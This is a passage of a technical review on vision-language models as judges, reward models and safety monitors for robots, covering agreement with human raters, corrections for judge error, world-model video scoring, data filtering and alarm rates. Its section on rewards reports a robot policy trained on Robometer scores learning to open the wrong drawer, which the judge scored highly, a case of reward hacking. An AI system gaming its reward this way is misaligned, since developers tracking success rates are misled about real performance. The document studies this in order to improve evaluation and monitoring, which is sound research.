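| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41 | 16 | 72% | 0.37 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47 | 14 | 62% | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 11 | 3 | 76% | 0.07 |
| A judge that never warns | 0 | 0 | 81% | 0.00 |

A judge that never warns would score higher on raw agreement than three of the six models. Nemotron also scores higher than Claude on that measure, although it shared only 3 of the observer's 19 warnings and Claude shared 16. Claude scores higher on kappa. These figures come from one observer and edited footage, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.58 means little.

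### Robots among pedestrians

In social navigation, where a robot moves among people, most existing comparisons test scene understanding, not risk. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) gave VLMs and people nearly the same images and questions, then scored each answer by how well it matched other people's answers. On the simpler of its two scores, the average person got 0.60 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an older open-weight model, got 0.46. The model scored far lower than people on questions about where people and things were (0.35 compared with 0.56), but almost the same on questions about how positions changed over time (0.58 compared with 0.59). Because people often gave different answers, 0.60 is a more realistic target than 1.

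In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), one expert robot operator checked a VLM's descriptions of people near a robot. The operator judged 14 of 17 descriptions correct when a person's distance had triggered the request to the VLM, and 65 of 108 when a person's gaze had triggered it. Checking finished descriptions probably produced more agreement than if the operator had described each clip first. Some behaviour also has more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, a person who stares at a robot may be welcoming it or just curious.

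In *Social-LLaVA* (2025), fifteen people scored the written answers of three models. Their scores show which answers they preferred, but not whether they would have rated the scene as the models did. The Social Navigation Protocol may be a better starting point for measuring agreement, because it uses human ratings of whether a robot's behaviour meets social expectations, and a VLM could rate the same behaviour. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, describes the protocol as one of the few real-world benchmarks in the field.

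### Crowd workers, robotics experts and safety assessors

Agreement with human raters can mean different things depending on who the raters are. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, usually after brief instructions, so their ratings show what ordinary viewers notice. Robotics experts know what a failing grasp looks like. Qualified safety assessors are trained to identify hazards and decide which risks are acceptable under a standard.

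The best evidence on risk ratings comes from Vasileva's three raters, who did three practice items before the test. The paper does not present them as experts in driving or safety, so they are closer to crowd workers than to either of the other groups. But three people can't represent the range of opinion in a large crowd, however many clips they rate.

Evidence from robotics experts is more scattered. Ten experts graded execution quality in Eval-Actions, and the models that came close to their grades had been trained on those grades. TouchSafeBench and the study of people near a robot each relied on one expert.

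There seem to be no direct comparisons between VLMs and qualified safety assessors in either driving or social navigation. The closest group is the BADAS annotators with defensive-driving certificates, but they marked when they would react to a developing crash, which is a narrower task than assessing risk. A safety assessor might object to a car that follows too closely for several minutes. If ordinary raters never thought it needed a warning, a VLM that agreed perfectly with them would miss the problem too.

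## What happens when the verdicts are put to use

A judge's errors matter more in some uses than in others. A researcher comparing two policies can tolerate many errors if they affect both policies equally, but a live alarm can be useless even at error rates that look acceptable in a benchmark.

### Scoring real robots without a person

In one well-documented use, a judge replaces the person who scores a robot's attempts. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, built stations where a robot arm tries a task, a VLM decides whether it succeeded, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. (AutoEval is unrelated to AutoEval-S, the model that grades execution quality.)

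The judge's task is much narrower than in FailBench. It receives one image and a question about one scene, such as whether the drawer is open. For each scene, the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma, a small open-weight VLM, on about 1,000 images that took less than ten minutes to collect. They used a judge only if it was right on more than 95% of test images, and otherwise retrained it on its mistakes.

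Six policies made 50 attempts at each of five tasks. AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run tests, and the researchers estimate that it saved more than 99% of the human time. Adding up the published counts gives 408 successes in 1,500 attempts according to AutoEval and 379 according to people. The largest disagreement was on folding a cloth:

| Policy | Successes in 50, AutoEval | Successes in 50, people |
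|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 12 |
| Open π0 | 12 | 3 |
| SuSIE | 9 | 10 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Octo | 4 | 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

Open π0 ranked second in AutoEval's scoring but fourth in people's. Chance may explain some of the difference, because the paper describes AutoEval and people scoring separate attempts. However, several of their counts on other tasks match exactly, including 47 and 38 out of 50, so people may have scored some of the same attempts.

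AutoEval also reruns any attempt in which a motor fails, often after a hard collision, and leaves the original attempt out of the success rate. It reports motor restarts to the user separately, so a developer who looks only at the success rate could miss that a policy is rough.

### How errors shrink the gap between policies

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and rejects 64% of failures. Its balanced accuracy is 0.77, the same as that of the best judge Navasardyan and colleagues tested. If θ is a policy's true success rate, a is the share of successes the judge accepts and b is the share of failures it accepts, then

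reported success rate = aθ + b(1 − θ).

Here a is 0.90 and b is 0.36. A policy that truly succeeds 30% of the time gets

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.52,

and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.63.

The true gap of 20 points appears as only 11, because the judge multiplies every gap by a − b, or 0.54. The better policy still comes first on average, but random variation can more easily reverse the order.

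This problem can occur even when the judge's results correlate highly with human results. If a and b are the same for every policy, the reported success rates are a linear function of the true ones. Apart from random variation, their correlation is then exactly 1, even though the reported rate is 52% for a policy that succeeds 30% of the time.

Weak policies gain the most from false acceptances. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares a trained success classifier with a simulator on 500 recorded attempts. The classifier accepted 268 of 276 successes and, according to the published rates, 24 of 224 failures. Its verdicts gave a success rate of 58.4%, close to the simulator's 55.2%. But with the same error rates, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed 19% of the time.

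### Correcting the reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

θ = (reported success rate − b) / (a − b).

For the weaker policy in the example, this is (0.522 − 0.36) / 0.54 = 0.30. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge text, with a and b estimated from a human-labelled sample.

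The correction makes the estimate less precise because dividing by 0.54 also magnifies random variation. With 100 rollouts and perfect labels, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With this judge and the correction, the margin would be about 18 points, even if a and b were known exactly.

The correction also requires a and b to be the same for every policy in the comparison. Suppose policy A succeeds 55% of the time and policy B 50%, but B's failures look more like successes, so the judge accepts 50% of them, compared with 36% of A's. The success rates based on the judge's verdicts are then 66% for A and 70% for B. Correcting both with b = 0.36 gives 55% for A and 63% for B, so the correction widens B's false lead from 4 points to 8.

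*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real text data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

Robot policies can differ in the same way. In the tray experiment by Guan and colleagues, training raised a simulated arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among failures in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor, the share that the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. The judge had not changed, but more of these failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the judge usually misses them. An error rate measured before training would therefore have been too low for the trained policy. Because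 these failures became much rarer, the ones the judge accepted still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

When Guru and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with five possible outcomes, its accuracy was 46.6%, 63.1% and 43.8% on the three policies' rollouts. This is weaker evidence because the policies also produced different mixes of outcomes.

A safer method is to have people label some rollouts from each policy. In its simplest form, the estimate is

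success rate in the labelled sample + (judge's rate on the unlabelled rollouts − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

If people count 50 successes in 100 of B's rollouts, and the judge accepts 68% of those 100 and 70% of B's other rollouts, B's estimated success rate is 0.50 + (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.52. The judge's bias largely cancels because it affects both acceptance rates. Fiedler found that a refined version, which weights the bracketed difference to reduce random variation, held up much better when error rates differed between models. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same approach to combine a few real robot trials with many simulated ones.

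### Judging video that a world model generated

VLMs also judge success in the videos that world models generate to test policies without a robot. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 judged such videos for six policies in 90 sessions each. The estimated success rates correlated at 0.983 with those of real robots.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a VLM in the same way in *WorldArena*, on five versions of one policy. Success rates were consistently higher in both world models they tried than in a conventional simulator. The researchers suggest that the world models had partly overfitted to successful examples, so the generated robot succeeded where the simulated one failed.

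*DreamTrue* (2026) supports this explanation, because people judged the videos instead of a VLM. For the baseline world model, the relationship was roughly

apparent success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087,

so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The world model often turned failed grasps into completed tasks. Correcting for the judge's errors alone can't fix this, since even a perfect judge would accept those videos. The calibration has to compare verdicts on generated videos with what happened when the same actions ran on a robot or in a simulator.

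WorldArena also uses Qwen3-VL to score how realistic each video is. Veo 3.1 scored highest of 14 world models for realistic interaction between robot and objects (0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for CtrlWorld). But on a separate measure of how closely the arm followed the path in the reference recording, Veo 3.1 scored 0.12 and CtrlWorld scored 0.48. So a VLM can judge a movement plausible even when the robot would have moved differently.

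Researchers have tried several ways to adapt judges to generated video:

- *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro all 81 frames of a clip and tells it to penalise weak or missing contact, objects that keep moving after the gripper withdraws, and sudden jumps to the finished state.
- *RoboWorld* (2026) gives GPT-4o one frame per second. Including the wrist camera when judging success made the results worse, probably because that view contains more visual errors.
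- *GigaWorld-1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL to score videos. Its scores matched human ones on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos, with a rank correlation of 0.757.

These judgements can be unreliable when VLMs see too few frames. In *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026) had three VLMs compare 200 pairs of videos, using 16 frames from each video. All three preferred the researchers' own method on all four criteria. But *RoboGaze* (2026), which tests how well VLMs find faults in generated robot video, reports that 16 evenly spaced frames miss 68% of the faults in long clips.

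### When the verdict is a reward

A policy trained on a judge's scores may learn to produce the failures that the judge scores highly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, with rewards from the scoring model Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and instead opened another drawer further also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own records, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the noise.

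The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. After training with Robometer, the arm's success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this increase and thought training was going well.

The cause was that Robometer could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures, which its overall accuracy hid. Its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, close to guessing, for separating them from wrong-drawer failures. Most other failures made little progress and scored low. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored well above average, so training made them more common.

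Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by re-rendering each attempt with the other drawers back in their original positions, so that moving them earned nothing. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9. This fix requires a scene that software can re-render, so it doesn't work on ordinary recordings of real robots. A simpler precaution is to compare the scores of different kinds of failure before training.

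### Choosing which recordings to keep

A judge used to filter data can easily discard more good clips than bad ones. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 4,088 robot demonstrations, of which human reviewers rejected 292, or 7.1%. In 1,000 such clips, the example judge from the ranking calculation would remove about 45 of the 71 bad ones but also 93 of the 929 good ones. The share of bad clips would fall from 7.1% to 3.0% of those remaining.

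Choghari and colleagues work at Scale, which sells data for training robots, so their report is the company's own account. They first gave a VLM the full rulebook and asked whether each clip should pass. With whole videos, the model caught more bad clips but rejected too many good ones. With a few sampled frames, it kept more good clips but missed most bad ones. A second pass by the same model did not help much.

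The researchers then asked the model about one fault at a time. In many rejected clips, the picture turned green in the last frame or last few frames. A model that samples the video may never receive those frames. The researchers put frames from across the clip on a single sheet, added the final frames with labels, and asked only about camera faults. The model then caught most of the green, pixelated and discoloured clips. A simple image-processing script caught slightly more, but raised more false alarms.

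The size of the improvement is unknown because the account omits how many faults the VLM caught and how many good clips it flagged. A green frame is also much easier to recognise than a crushed object. Choghari and colleagues found that separate checks for unfinished tasks and unrecoverable mistakes were useful for choosing clips to review, but they advise having a person confirm every rejection.

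For videos from cameras worn by people, the best system was a small statistical model that used measurements such as blur, movement and clip length. It had an AUROC of 0.80, and adding a VLM's answers raised that by only 0.0008.

### Alarms when danger is rare

Precision falls as danger becomes rarer, and a live monitor watches mostly harmless behaviour. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 60% of dangerous clips and 30% of harmless ones. In 100,000 clips it gives

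100 × 0.60 = 60 true alarms

and

99,900 × 0.30 = 29,970 false ones.

Only about one in 500 alarms is true, and the monitor misses 40 dangerous clips. If each clip lasts ten seconds, a working robot would trigger a false alarm about every 33 seconds, and its owner would soon switch the monitor off.

Half of the alarms would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to about 0.06%. If a second judge with the same error rates and independent errors had to confirm each alarm, only one confirmed alarm in 250 would be true, and the pair would detect only 36% of the dangerous clips.

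### A fast model backed by a slow one

A monitor also has to respond before the harm is done. HD-Guard, by Pu and colleagues, divides the work between two VLMs. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which has 9 billion parameters, labels each frame green, yellow or red. Green lets the robot continue, red stops it immediately, and yellow sends recent frames to Qwen3-VL-30B, a slower model that reasons about what might happen next. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps labeling frames and can still stop the robot. The system samples one frame per second while the label is green and five after a yellow or red label.

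The table compares HD-Guard with its fast model alone and with the best single model on the 438 household accident videos.

| | HD-Guard | MiniCPM-o 4.5 alone | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 24.9 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
| Premature warnings | 24.9% | 45.0% | 53.9% |
| Well-timed warnings | 15.1% | 12.8% | 22.2% |
| Missed hazards | 32.2% | 29.7% | 8.7% |

HD-Guard scored lower than InternVL3.5-8B but higher than the other fifteen single models. It gave fewer than half as many premature warnings as InternVL3.5-8B but missed nearly four times as many hazards. The false-alarm rates of HD-Guard and the single models on harmless videos are unknown.

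Adding the slow model raised the average delay only slightly, from 3.07 seconds for the fast model alone to 3.10. Qwen3-Omni, a larger single model, averaged 6.25 seconds. But three seconds is still too long for many household accidents. In the hot-oil video, only 0.4 seconds separate the first sign of danger from the point of no return.

Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's warnings come 2.39 seconds early on average, which makes up for most of its delay of about three seconds. This is not very reassuring, because the safety score seems to use the moment in the video that the system flags, without adding the delay. If so, a warning scored as well timed would reach the robot about three seconds after that moment, and one early enough to make up for the delay would often score zero as premature.

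They also varied how many frames HD-Guard received after a possible danger:

| Frames per second | Safety score | Well-timed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.46 | 13.70% |
| 5 | 25.00 | Not stated |
| 10 | 24.88 | 16.21% |

Their explanation is that at 1 frame per second, the short period when a warning is useful can fall between frames, while at 10, the extra frames add little information and lead to slightly more premature warnings. The explanation for 1 frame per second makes sense, but the difference between 5 and 10 is too small to need one. One video going from 0 to 50 points would change the average by 50 / 438 = 0.11 points, about as much as that difference. Even the gain from 1 to 5 frames per second equals only seven videos going from zero to full marks.

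### Checks on named faults

Asking about specific faults has the best published evidence among the remedies for false alarms. *RoboGaze* does this with 30 types of fault, such as a hand passing through a cup. It divides a video into the steps of the task and sends each step to as many as three of six specialised prompts. A final prompt then checks every reported fault against the video. The benchmark has 914 generated clips, of which 210 have no fault. These are the results with Gemma 4 31B:

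| Method | Fault-free clips with no fault reported | Severe faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 11% | – |
| One prompt with the list of faults | 58% | – |
| RoboGaze without the final check | 21% | 94% |
| Full RoboGaze | 86% | 91% |

The list of faults helps, but VLMs given specialised prompts without a final check report many faults that aren't there. The check removes most of these false reports and lowers recall on severe faults by only 3 points. On average, eight VLMs reported no fault in 17% of fault-free clips with the ordinary prompt and in 85% with the full system.

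RoboGaze also helped choose usable demonstrations. When researchers used each method to pick the better half of a set of generated clips, 80% of the clips picked with RoboGaze were usable, compared with 71% for the best competing method. But RoboGaze does not assess safety, and it has been tested only on generated video. The researchers warn that a report listing no faults does not replace human oversight before a robot acts.

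### Letting the judge abstain

A judge that can decline to answer should make fewer confident mistakes, but only if it can recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. AutoEval trains some judges to answer "invalid" when, for example, an object is out of reach, and then calls a person if resetting the scene fails. Three of RoboGaze's fault types are for cases that can't be decided from the frames. Neither paper's main results show how much the option to decline helps by itself.

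Choghari and colleagues provide the closest measurement, again from Scale's own data. They let a model approve the clips it was most confident about and sent the rest to people. When the model approved half of all clips, it let through 4% of the clips with badly positioned hands and 17% of the clips in which the person leaned on something for support. When it approved 70%, it let through 52% of the leaning clips. Random approval at that rate would let through 70% of them, so the model's confidence helped only modestly. VLMs' confidence was less useful still in VISOR, where their stated probabilities barely tracked their errors.

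### Human review of a sample

Well-established statistical methods can correct each policy's estimated success rate using human labels for some of its rollouts. The same approach is much less useful for finding rare dangers. In the alarm example, 69,970 clips trigger no alarm, and 40 of them are dangerous. A person who reviewed 1,000 of these clips at random would find, on average, about 0.6 dangerous clips.

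Reviewing only the flagged clips can't reveal problems the VLM missed. A better sample would include clips that other signals mark as unusual, such as a spike in force, a sudden stop or a user complaint.

### Force and distance sensors

Few published tests combine force or distance sensors with a VLM judge. AutoEval limits the effort of each joint, monitors that effort during every attempt and restarts failed motors. This protects the robot and the scene, but Zhou and colleagues don't measure how many harmful contacts the readings reveal or whether the readings improve the verdicts.

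Giving the sensor readings to the VLM may be the wrong way to combine the two. When Farooq and colleagues added laser-scanner distances to the input of small VLMs, recall on unsafe frames stayed close to zero. A program that stops the robot whenever force or distance crosses a limit doesn't need a VLM to interpret the readings, and it can react in much less than three seconds. The VLM could then check for dangers that these sensors can't detect, such as a sealed container in a microwave.

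### Missed events in real use

There seems to be very little field data on how many dangerous events VLM monitors miss. Scale's figures on approved clips come closest, but they cover faults in training recordings, not accidents, and Scale compared the model with its reviewers' labels instead of tracking what happened later.

Data on missed events are hard to collect because they leave no alarm in the monitor's log. Finding them requires another source, such as force readings, incident reports or a person who watches everything. A station like AutoEval already has some of this information, since it logs joint effort and motor failures alongside the video. Running a VLM monitor on those videos would show how many of the hard collisions it misses.
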